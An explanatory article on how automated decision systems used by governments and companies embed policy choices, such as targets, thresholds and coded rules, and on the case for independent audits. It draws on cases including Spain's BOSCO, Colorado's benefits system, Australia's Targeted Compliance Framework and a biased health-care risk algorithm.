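# Independent oversight of automated decisions by governments and companies

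## What is an automated decision, and who designs it?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that produces the score or recommendation the decision is based on. Governments use these systems to assess benefit claims, screen people who want to enter the country and flag payments that look like fraud. Companies use them to shortlist job applicants, price insurance and grant or refuse credit. The agency or company that uses a system on people is its deployer, whether it wrote the software or bought it. The system's designers are the people and companies that determine how it reaches its results: programmers and data scientists, the vendor that sells the product, and the officials who specify what it should do.

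Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, observed that public bodies more often use algorithms to inform an official's decision than to replace the official. Canada's federal rules cover both uses. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision counts as partly automated even if the software only gives an officer a score or a summary of the file and the officer makes the final decision. The rules cover simple tools that apply a list of criteria as well as artificial intelligence. They exclude software that only applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement. That boundary can be hard to draw in practice, since somebody has to interpret a regulation before anyone can program it.

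### Written rules and learned patterns

In a rules-based system, people write the rules and software applies them. For example, a delivery firm's job site might turn away everyone who answers "no" when asked if they have a driving licence. Somebody at the firm decided that drivers need a licence, and the software enforces that decision in the same way for every applicant.

A learned system gets its rules from past data. A lender, for instance, collects the records of earlier borrowers, and a statistical program searches them for combinations of facts that were associated with repayment. It then scores new applicants by how closely they resemble the people who repaid. The finished model may lower an applicant's score for a recent change of address even if nobody at the lender wrote that rule. People still make two large choices, the target (the quantity the model learns to predict) and the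 threshold (the score at which the lender's treatment of an applicant changes).

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, add that some learned systems imitate earlier human decisions rather than predict an outcome. For example, an essay-grading program trained on teachers' marks may match them closely by rewarding long words, which good writers tend to use, without checking whether the essay makes sense. They also warn against blaming machine learning for every problem, since plain software with hand-written rules can misstate a policy, leave out relevant facts and give people nobody to argue with.

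### One application, from form to letter

In an invented case, a regional parliament funds a winter heating grant for "households that cannot afford adequate heating". The region's welfare agency buys software to rank the applications. Rosa, a 58-year-old office cleaner who rents a flat with old electric heaters, applies in January.

The form asks about the household's income over the past three months, who lives there and how they heat the home. Somebody chose three months rather than twelve, which works against Rosa because the adult son who lives with her raised the household's income by working overtime all through December. Somebody also left out any question about health, so Rosa can't report her lung disease, which makes a cold flat dangerous. Real forms have similar gaps. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor filling in a form that determined whether a sick person would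 get a state-provided caregiver. The assessor recorded that the person, an amputee, had no foot problems.

Next the software turns the answers into points for "need", a word that the parliament never defined. The agency settled on three components: low income, household make-up and heating cost. On each, an applicant gets a mark between 0 and 1, and Rosa's marks are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Weights then fix how much each component counts. The vendor's standard setting allots 50 points to income, 30 to household make-up and 20 to heating cost, which gives Rosa

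(0.5 × 50) + (0.4 × 30) + (0.9 × 20) = 25 + 12 + 18 = 55.

If the weights had been 40, 20 and 40, the same answers would have scored 20 + 8 + 36 = 64. Either set of weights is a defensible interpretation of "cannot afford adequate heating".

Rosa's score is below the cut-off of 60. The agency chose that number to fit its budget. It could pay for 4,000 grants, and when its staff ran the previous year's applications through the software, a cut-off of 60 yielded about that many. A caseworker then looks at Rosa's result. The agency lets officials override the system, meaning replace its result in a particular case, only when the score is from 57 to 59 and a supervisor signs. The caseworker knows about Rosa's lungs but can't use that knowledge to change the result.

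Finally, the agency writes to Rosa that the application "did not reach this year's priority level". Someone also drafted that sentence and decided to leave out the score, the income figure and the cut-off. If the agency had included the income figure, Rosa could have replied that the overtime ended on New Year's Eve.

Nothing malfunctioned here. A technician who tested the software against its specification would pass it.

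Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020), writing for the Polish digital-rights foundation Panoptykon, use a fictional case to illustrate further choices. A hospital has 50 places in a health-support programme and more than 1,200 patients, and its managers ask a data scientist for a model to select the neediest. The data scientist asks the doctors what "needy" means and whether it is worse to miss some sick patients or to give places to some healthy ones. Calculation cannot answer these questions or determine when the model is good enough to use. Foryciarz et al. point out that engineers often make this last decision alone, though it is a political one when a system seriously affects people's lives.

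### Who makes the choices

Designer discretion is the freedom to choose among rules, targets, inputs and cut-offs that the law or the client leaves open. In Rosa's case, several parties had some of this discretion. The parliament chose a vague phrase and a fixed sum of money. The agency chose the questions, the cut-off, the limits on overrides and the wording of the letter, while the weights came with the vendor's product. A programmer also made a choice that nobody else noticed. The specification called for "household income" without defining whether it included a grown-up child's wages, and the programmer added up every wage earned at the address. The legal scholar Danielle Citron has argued that programmers who fill such gaps take over the authority to make policy. Busuioc extends the point to how a system balances competing values, such as accuracy and fairness, and concludes that system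 designers "effectively become policy-makers".

An agency that buys its software may know little about how it was designed. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), which draws on accounts from city employees, describes cities that had to negotiate and sign contracts with AI vendors before they could get access to the systems. The contracts required the cities to keep paying but gave the vendors little responsibility for fixing any harm. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed it five support calls. Some employees did negotiate over who would pay if residents sued for bias. A contract can therefore settle some responsibility in advance, but a city that signs before it examines a system loses most of its leverage to negotiate.

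When something goes wrong, this division of labour makes it hard to say whose decision it was. If Rosa complains, the caseworker can point to the score, the vendor to the agency's settings, the agency to the budget, and the parliament to the agency's expertise. Each would be partly right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the result as a decision that no one seems to have made. Foryciarz and colleagues do not accept this as an excuse. They hold a system's owners and the data scientists they employ responsible for the data they picked, the objective they kept, and the choice to automate the decision. That seems right in principle, but to act on it, an outsider has to find out who chose what.

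### Why outsiders cannot see in

A system is opaque when affected people or reviewers cannot see how it reached a result. Secrecy, technical complexity and lack of expertise can each cause opacity, and a remedy for one may not address another.

Secrecy is the simplest reason outsiders can't see how a system works. The owner could show them but declines to, usually citing trade secrets, security or the fear that applicants will game the rules. Busuioc notes that both American freedom-of-information law and European data protection law make exceptions for trade secrets, so a company can hide even a decision tree, which is little more than a chart of yes-or-no questions.

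Technical complexity is a different obstacle, because it remains even when a system is fully disclosed. A neural network passes data through many layers of small calculations, often with millions of adjustable weights or more, and its own engineers often cannot say which facts about a person produced the result. Publishing the weights would not explain the result to anyone else. Lack of expertise can be an obstacle even when the system is open and fairly simple. A judge who receives a risk score for a defendant is unlikely to be able to assess the data and assumptions behind it, and public agencies often turn to algorithms because they are short of money, which also makes it hard for them to hire people who could.

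Complexity is sometimes avoidable. COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, draws on 137 facts about each person. According to research that Busuioc cites, models with two or three facts predict about as well. The company has also kept its source code from the public, so defendants face secrecy as well as complexity. Foryciarz and colleagues argue that the popular image of AI as an unknowable "black box" helps designers and owners avoid questions. Many of the systems that critics have exposed as biased use old statistical methods that a specialist can understand without much trouble, and the "black box" label belongs to neural networks.

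A Spanish program named BOSCO shows how opaque even a simple eligibility checker can be. It determines who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for poorer and otherwise vulnerable households. A ministry created the software, and energy companies use it to decide on customers' applications, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, had taken dozens of calls from people whom the system had wrongly turned down. It requested the program's documentation and learned from it that BOSCO was rejecting eligible applicants. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain: Legal fight over an algorithm's code* reports that a bereaved pensioner could qualify by status whatever their income, but if they applied on grounds of low income and earned too much, BOSCO rejected the application without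 checking whether they qualified by status.

More than half a million people had received refusals by the time AlgorithmWatch wrote. Many of those refusals may have been correct, but outsiders could not tell how many were wrong without the code. Applicants were in an even worse position because their refusals came without reasons. It made no difference to them that BOSCO used rules rather than a neural network. On paper, the program only applied criteria from a regulation, which is close to the kind of work that Canada's guide excludes.

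### Checking from outside

Busuioc uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability unless someone can impose a sanction, and that the purpose of the sanction is to get the system changed.

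Several kinds of institution could have reviewed Rosa's case. Rosa could have appealed, but how much an appeal helps depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. Rosa managed only the first of these steps. An ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints about government, could have obtained the file and recommended a change, though ombudsmen usually cannot order one. A court could have struck down the refusal.

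All of these start from a complaint, but an audit can start without one. An audit examines a system against stated criteria in order to hold someone to account. The method draws partly on older tests for discrimination. Kun explains that in these tests, two people who differ only in a trait such as ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them. An auditor with the heating agency's records might notice that families with seasonal overtime fail in large numbers, which no single appeal would reveal. Much depends on whether the auditor is independent, meaning that the agency does not control the auditor's appointment, pay, access or publication.

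The argument for outside checks is that designers exercise power, so someone outside their control should be able to examine and correct their choices. Designers exercise public power when their choices determine what a citizen receives from the state, and market power when their choices determine who gets a job or a loan.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that software mostly replaces bureaucracies, which have long had to give reasons and hear challenges precisely because individual officials are fallible. This is their answer to the objection that human officials' thinking is also opaque and nobody audits it. The case for overseeing companies is harder to make, because a person refused by one lender can try another, whereas a citizen has only one welfare agency, and the law generally leaves firms free to decide badly. They reply that high-stakes decisions demand justification whoever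 makes them, out of respect for the people affected. This moral argument is stronger when people have few alternatives, as they would if most employers in a town bought the same screening product. Even Foryciarz and colleagues, who want democratic control over design choices, concede that public scrutiny of every choice in every system is neither feasible nor necessary.

Outsiders have had mixed success in examining BOSCO and getting its faults fixed. Civio found errors using only the documents and worked with the government to fix some of them. It first requested the source code in 2018, and Civio (2025) reported that Spain's Supreme Court had ordered its release in September 2025. The judges reasoned that a fault in such a program has a "multiplier effect", wrongly denying thousands of people what one clerk's mistake would deny to one. They also noted that Spanish law provided no independent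 authority to supervise this kind of software. At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the code. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing to use the judgment against other agencies that withhold their algorithms, with social security and the public employment services among its first targets.

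## How does turning law into code change the law?

The programmer who added a grown-up son's wages to Rosa's household income settled, for every applicant, a question that the regional parliament had left open. If the welfare agency had put the same definition into a regulation, applicants could at least have read it and objected. American administrative law sharply distinguishes making rules from deciding individual cases, and Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), used this distinction to explain why the usual safeguards fail when software takes over an agency's decisions.

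### General rules and single cases

An American agency adjudicates when it decides something about one person or a few people based on their particular circumstances, such as whether Rosa's son lives at home. It makes a rule when it sets a policy for many people, such as counting adult children's wages as household income. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two cases about Colorado taxes. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), property owners faced a special tax that depended on their individual situations, and the Court held that the city owed them due process, which usually means notice and a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the tax applied to property owners generally, and the Court found no right to a hearing because so many people could not all have a direct say.

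Congress later gave the public another way to influence general policies by requiring agencies to seek and consider comments before they adopt many kinds of rule. Public comment complements a hearing, where Rosa could correct a wrong fact but would have little chance to reopen the policy. It can't replace the hearing, because it can't establish whether the agency has her facts right.

When a caseworker enters a claimant's details, benefits software decides the case by applying the programmers' version of the rules. Citron argues that this version drifts from the official one because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English, programmers rarely know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than a weighing of several factors. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to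 further exceptions. If a programmer codes only the three-month limit, the software applies it to everyone in the system, including people who are exempt. Officials can also cause drift by giving programmers an office's informal practices as if they were policy.

### Colorado's wrong rules

Colorado launched its Benefits Management System in September 2004 to handle claims for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into "decision tables", and the contractor EDS built the engine that applies the tables to each claimant's details. Citron found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007.

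Many of the errors denied people help that the law provided. The system refused Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. It also refused Medicaid to pregnant women, stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, and did not recognise phone bills as a household expense. Some errors gave benefits to people who did not qualify, such as food stamps for college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

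Citron's count comes from the notes the state issued when it corrected the tables, so it leaves out wrong rules that nobody had noticed. It also doesn't show how many people each wrong rule affected. Food stamp error rates give some idea of the scale. The state's rate rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Citron attributes many of the system's errors to miscoded rules, though caseworkers also got facts wrong.

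EDS had not tested the system for mistakes in the policy, and the state had tried it out in a few counties for only 20 days. Programmers took about two years to fix the cancer rule, even though newspapers had reported the error. In the meantime, caseworkers typed in false data to get correct results, and officials published nearly 6,000 pages of instructions for working around the faults.

Citron uses a hypothetical claimant to explain why neither hearings nor public comment solved the problem. A 60-year-old woman who receives food stamps loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. She is homeless under federal law, which can increase her food stamps, but the system does not classify her that way. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives.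 The result might also depend on whether she was a "beggar", a question that the real system included for caseworkers but that no federal or state policy told them to ask.

The woman needs a hearing if the caseworker got a fact wrong, but if a programmer invented a rule, the public should have had a chance to comment on it. She can't tell which happened, and her caseworker may not be able to either, because the system kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each result). At a hearing, the officer is likely to trust the computer. An expert could explain the code, but under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) courts weigh the benefit of an extra procedure against its cost. Deciphering a whole program costs far more than one person's food stamps, even if the answer would help thousands of later claimants. Public comment fails too, because people can comment on a draft regulation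 but nobody shows them the decision tables.

Citron proposes that agencies first decide whether to automate a decision at all. Legal theorists distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance (a speed limit), from standards, which leave it to judgement (drive with reasonable care). Citron uses this distinction to help agencies choose which decisions to leave to people. For the decisions they automate, Citron wants meaningful notice, stronger protections at hearings, and new procedures to replace the public's lost role in rulemaking. Because a claimant can rarely expose a fault in the code by arguing a single case, Citron would also rely partly on "inquisitorial" quality control, in which someone investigates the system itself.

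### The reason for having expert agencies

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that automation can weaken the case for giving agencies power, a more basic problem that better notices and hearings would not solve. The American Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, but courts let Congress hand much of that power to agencies because agencies build up expertise and can respond flexibly to complicated problems. An agency that adopts a system it doesn't understand gives up that expertise, and if the system leaves no room for judgement, the agency also gives up flexibility. In a lawsuit over an Arkansas algorithm that cut disabled people's home care, officials admitted that they did not know how it worked.

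Software can also limit which policies officials adopt in the first place. Citron cites a legal-services worker in Massachusetts who recalled that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

The argument is strongest when an agency cannot explain its own decisions, and weaker when officials understand the rules and use software to do the arithmetic. A legislature may also prefer a strict rule to flexibility, to stop officials from treating similar people differently. Calo and Citron ask agencies to choose technology that adds to their expertise and responsiveness, not to give it up. In Australia, parliament explicitly preferred flexibility, but the software kept applying a strict rule.

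### From "must" to "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss required tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, the agency Services Australia pays and cancels benefits, and private employment firms supervise most of the job seekers. Missing a task can lead to a demerit. After five demerits, and an assessment of whether the requirements suit them, people can enter the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person's payments are cancelled, and they lose four weeks' payment and have to reapply. A largely automated computer system runs the process.

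Until 8 April 2022, an official considering a cancellation had to decide whether the person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and whether they had a reasonable excuse. If they had no excuse, the official "must" impose the penalty. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

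According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officials who found no reasonable excuse still recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The software had no step for the new question and officials did not consider it on their own, so the system kept applying the repealed "must" for almost 27 months. The cancellations were unlawful because nobody exercised the discretion that parliament had created. Using software was not unlawful in itself, since Australian law allows the department to make social security decisions by computer.

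### How everyone missed it

The misunderstanding began during drafting, when the department's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers did not consider how the new wording would affect automated cancellations, and assumed the policy staff understood its implications. The department meant the amendment to bring the statute into line with existing practice, and the memorandum explaining the bill to parliament also indicated that processes would stay the same.

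Services Australia came close to finding the problem in April 2021, when its staff asked what removing "must" would mean and described a meeting about the bill as "critically important". After the meeting, the department repeated that the bill would support existing processes rather than change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the government introduced the bill a month later. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself that its processes could stay the same.

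As a result, the programmers received no new requirement. Before each software release, the department tested whether the code matched its "business rules", the written version of the policy that programmers work from. Nobody had revised those rules to include the discretion, so software that ignored it could still pass the tests.

Later quality checks had the same weakness. The department's reviews looked mainly at the content of individual decisions and did not check whether the computer system complied with the law. Services Australia had a tool for checking whether legislation supported a decision, but the Ombudsman thought it was unlikely to catch these cancellations because staff believed the automated process was lawful. Another team investigated cases of serious harm to customers, looking for signs such as poor administration. A cancellation that followed the standard procedure would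 probably not have shown any such signs.

Some of the department's checks found other faults. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) lists three incidents that affected 1,326 people, including defects that kept people in the penalty zone for too long. In those cases the software did something its owners had not intended. Even so, staff who came across the first problem in 2020 misjudged it, and the department did not fix it until August 2023. The cancellations were harder to catch because the software did what its owners intended, so someone had to compare the process with the statute to find the fault.

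Parliament had tried to provide a safeguard in the same 2022 Act, which required the head of the department to establish a Digital Protections Framework with rules on natural justice, bias and transparency. The department drafted one, then postponed it after a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme. DEWR was still considering comments on a draft in late October 2026, more than four years after the Act.

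### Ten months of delay and 964 people

Outside lawyers who were advising the department on another issue pointed out the error in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but it did not pause the cancellations until 4 July 2024. It made no public announcement at the time and did not inform the Ombudsman until late November.

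The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) confirms this number and counts 985 decisions, since some people lost their payments more than once. The figure of 9,642 comes from misreading a footnote marker, the 2 after "964" in the first report, as part of the number. The advocacy group Economic Justice Australia estimates that about 310,000 people were affected by cancellations under a different power.

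Indigenous Australians made up 46% of those affected but only about 16% of the people using the employment service. The lack of discretion can't explain that gap by itself, because earlier decisions by employment firms and officials determined who reached the final penalty. But it did remove officials' last chance to consider a person's circumstances.

These cancellations remain on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), Duggan, the head of the department, expected them to resume in early 2027, with people involved in key parts of the decision. On 26 October 2026, the department resumed using a separate power to cancel payments when people do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre and four other groups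 objected that the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions.

### Is a coding error a rule?

A sceptic could reply that Citron is wrong to call these ordinary mistakes policymaking. Nobody in Colorado set out to deprive cancer patients of Medicaid, and Calo and Citron attribute such faults more often to mistakes or inattention than to malice. American law defines a rule as an agency statement "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", and a programmer's slip isn't designed to do any of these. Human officials misread regulations too, and nobody calls that making policy. It would also be absurd to hold a public consultation on a rule that contradicts a statute, when the agency should simply correct it.

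The sceptic is right that public consultation could not have made Colorado's income limit for cancer patients lawful. But a mistake in software can reach thousands of people, as Spain's Supreme Court pointed out in the BOSCO case. When a caseworker misreads a regulation, a colleague may read it correctly, and the difference between their decisions may prompt an investigation. A miscoded rule affects every caseworker's decisions until someone changes the code. Caseworkers have to follow it unless they find a way around it, as Colorado's did by entering false data.

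An error in the code has the force of a rule in that it is general, governs future cases and binds officials. But nobody with authority adopted it, gave reasons for it or published it. The error is also harder to notice because people in the same position all get the same wrong answer. An appeal may correct the decision for one of them without changing the code.

The Australian case looks even less like a slip, because officials kept the old process on purpose, although they misunderstood what the new law required. From March 2024, the department had draft legal advice that the cancellations were probably unlawful, but it continued them for months. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had apparently chosen to let job seekers bear the risk. Even if the problem began as an error, continuing was by then a policy choice.

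It makes sense to treat such a fault as an error when judging its validity, and as a rule when looking for it and repairing it. An agency should check the code against the statute itself whenever the law changes. The Ombudsman's guide on automated decisions recommends tests based on the legislation, when an agency modifies a system and at intervals throughout its life. Tests triggered only by modifications would have missed the Australian error, because the law changed and the code did not.

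The agency also has to find and compensate everyone affected, including people who never complained. The Australian department began contacting them in June 2025. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully, so it had to make the missing decisions up to three years late. Its first letters did not give the date of the cancellation or the reasons for it, and people who disagreed with the outcome had to find old information to challenge it. The Ombudsman found this process unfair. Even so, by 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation in 651 cases, which suggests that about two-thirds of the 964 people would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion.

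## What policy choices sit inside a predictive model?

In Colorado and Australia, investigators could find the faults by comparing the software's rules with the statute. That comparison is much harder for a learned model, because its rules come from old records and few statutes specify what a model should predict. The people who build a model still make policy when they choose its target, the records it learns from, and the threshold.

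### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run "care management" programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had risk scores and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured.

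The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs. Its designers had left race out of the inputs. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not reflect need equally well for everyone. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

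The gap arose because the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An accurate prediction of spending therefore understates how ill Black patients are, and testing how accurately the software predicts cost would not reveal the problem.

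Predicting cost was a defensible choice. The programme exists partly to save money, insurers already hold good spending data, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products by how well they predicted spending. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted.

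| Target | Black patients' share of the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but made the model worse at finding expensive patients. The top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the cost model and 12.1% under the illness model. Doctors' judgement made much less difference than the choice of target. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

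The study's abstract reports a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, and PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives the same figures rounded. They come from a simulation that kept the original scores but replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figures show how far the selection was from treating equally ill patients equally, but a new target alone did not produce that change.

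### What researchers have learned since

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with White patients at the same score. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined cost with illness, which reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth and 84% according to PBS.

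This correction was voluntary. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the study named neither the product nor its developer, so patients could not tell from it whether their hospital used the software. Eight large insurers declined to comment. The researchers offered to help remove bias from other health algorithms for free, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* reported, but companies with similar products could ignore the offer.

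*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) supports the original diagnosis. It compared two models that were identical except that one was trained on cost and the other on illness. Training on illness substantially reduced the gap. The models differed by about 0.47 chronic conditions, among patients who averaged 1.35, and the difference also appeared among people with high blood pressure.

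Better records can sometimes solve the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe from those that somebody could measure with more effort. A health system could assess patients' needs in detail if it paid for the work. A court can't learn who commits another crime after release, because some offenders are never caught, so designers of criminal risk scores use new arrests instead. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, point out that arrests also reflect where the police patrol, so a model trained on them carries past policing into future decisions.

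Designers must also decide whether to predict what will happen with an intervention or without it. A patient may cost less because they joined a care programme, and a child may be safer because a social worker investigated, but the records do not show what would have happened otherwise. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tests whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, predict the outcome without the intervention. For care programmes, the test treats a patient's expected cost without enrolment as the correct answer, although the paper acknowledges that cost is an imperfect measure of need. A model could therefore score perfectly while still using cost to represent need, the policy choice that disadvantaged Black patients.

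### Where to set the cut-off

Once a model has scored everyone, somebody has to choose the threshold. Suppose a welfare agency has 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom are committing fraud, and is considering two thresholds.

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 80 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 50 | 80 |
| Frauds missed | 50 | 20 |
| Honest people flagged | 30 | 120 |

The lower cut-off catches 30 more frauds than the higher one but wrongly flags 90 more people. An agency choosing between them is deciding whether catching one more fraud justifies wrongly flagging three more people.

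The agency can use data to estimate how much money a typical fraud costs and how long honest claimants wait while staff investigate their claims, but data cannot settle how much hardship honest people should bear so that the agency recovers the money. With a better model, the agency would have better options, but someone would still have to choose between them unless the model made no mistakes.

Choosing the cut-off by accuracy still involves a value judgement. The higher cut-off gives the right result for 920 of the 1,000 people and the lower one for 860, but this measure counts a missed fraud and a wrongful flag as equally bad. That weighting is odd if a flag stops someone's rent money. If a flag only leads to a phone call, the lower cut-off may be easy to defend.

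Vendors often choose a model's threshold before the customer uses it. Amazon's face-matching service Rekognition came with a default confidence threshold of 80%. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the software at that setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A disproportionate number of those members were Black or Latino. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99% or more for many police uses, but a police department that never changed the default would have used 80%, which nobody had chosen for policing.

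Designers also have to decide what counts as treating groups fairly. ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the reoffending score, made different kinds of mistakes about Black and White defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Researchers later showed that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and that an imperfect score generally cannot meet both when the groups have different rearrest rates. Mulligan and Bamberger regard both definitions as defensible, but they found little sign that the public agencies using the scores had carefully considered which one to adopt.

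### Buying policy as if it were equipment

Mulligan and Bamberger mainly object that American agencies leave policy choices to vendors because they buy predictive software much as they buy other goods. Procurement rules are meant to secure a good price and fair competition between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the contract. Federal law also exempts contracts and internal management from public comment, so a cut-off that might need public comment in a regulation can take effect unnoticed as a software setting.

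The city employees who signed contracts before they could examine a vendor's system were in a common position. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who used public-records requests to ask 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

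Wisconsin's use of COMPAS shows how a serious legal question can go unexamined in this way. Loomis, a defendant whose sentencing judge had received a COMPAS score, argued that the software unlawfully took gender into account. The courts never established exactly how it did so. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, the federal government's lawyers conceded that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question" but advised the Court not to hear this case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the use of gender, and concluded that the state had left the decision to the vendor.

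Less obvious choices can do as much harm. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several shops that served East African Muslim communities from accepting food stamps, after software flagged their sales as suspicious. Many purchases were large, made minutes apart or for even-dollar amounts. A reporter found ordinary explanations: women often shopped together, families without cars bought a month's meat at once, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered meat by the dollar rather than the pound. Somebody had chosen, perhaps without thinking about it, to judge all shoppers by one model of normal shopping.

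The type of model can also introduce assumptions. PredPol, a program that dozens of police departments have used to predict where crimes will happen, adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Aftershocks become rarer with time and distance, but crimes may not follow the same pattern, and people report some crimes much less reliably than instruments record earthquakes.

### Which choices need a public reason?

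Mulligan and Bamberger use two questions from American case law to identify which choices in a program involve policy that concerns the public. Software that monitors an agency's computer network or manages its supplies may involve no such choices. No agency could hold a consultation on every setting in every program, and Mulligan and Bamberger don't propose one.

One test of whether a modelling choice is a policy choice is whether it limits what officials can decide later. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the parole board had adopted a list of factors and a table that converted the severity of a prisoner's offence and a numerical score into a range of months in prison. The board called these general statements of policy, but the court held that they would substantially affect actual decisions, so the public should have had a chance to take part in making them.

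The other question is whether the choice is a value judgement about how to carry out the law, which neither the statute nor technical knowledge determines. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a rule required "appropriate" fences for dangerous animals, and an internal memo set the height at eight feet. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the more specific a number is, the harder it is to claim that it was already implicit in the law.

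The fraud cut-off meets both tests if staff routinely act on the flags and no statute sets the number. Mulligan and Bamberger would then require the agency to show that it considered alternatives and had reasons for its choice. More generally, they want agencies to justify what a system optimises, what data it uses, what its model assumes and how staff work with its results. The agency could give this justification without the full public-comment procedure. If it had no record of its reasoning, people could challenge its use of the system in court as "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American judges apply to unreasoned agency decisions.

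Judges have already demanded this kind of reasoning about errors. In 1990 a federal court sent a decision on carbon monoxide monitors in mines back to the safety agency because the agency had analysed false negatives but ignored false positives. None of these cases concerned machine learning, however, and they are easier to extend to some choices than to others. The consequences of a cut-off are visible. The choice between two statistical methods may affect people just as much, but an agency might not discover this until it has tried both. The argument also depends on law that binds government agencies, so it would not have applied to the company that chose cost as its target and sold the product to private health systems.

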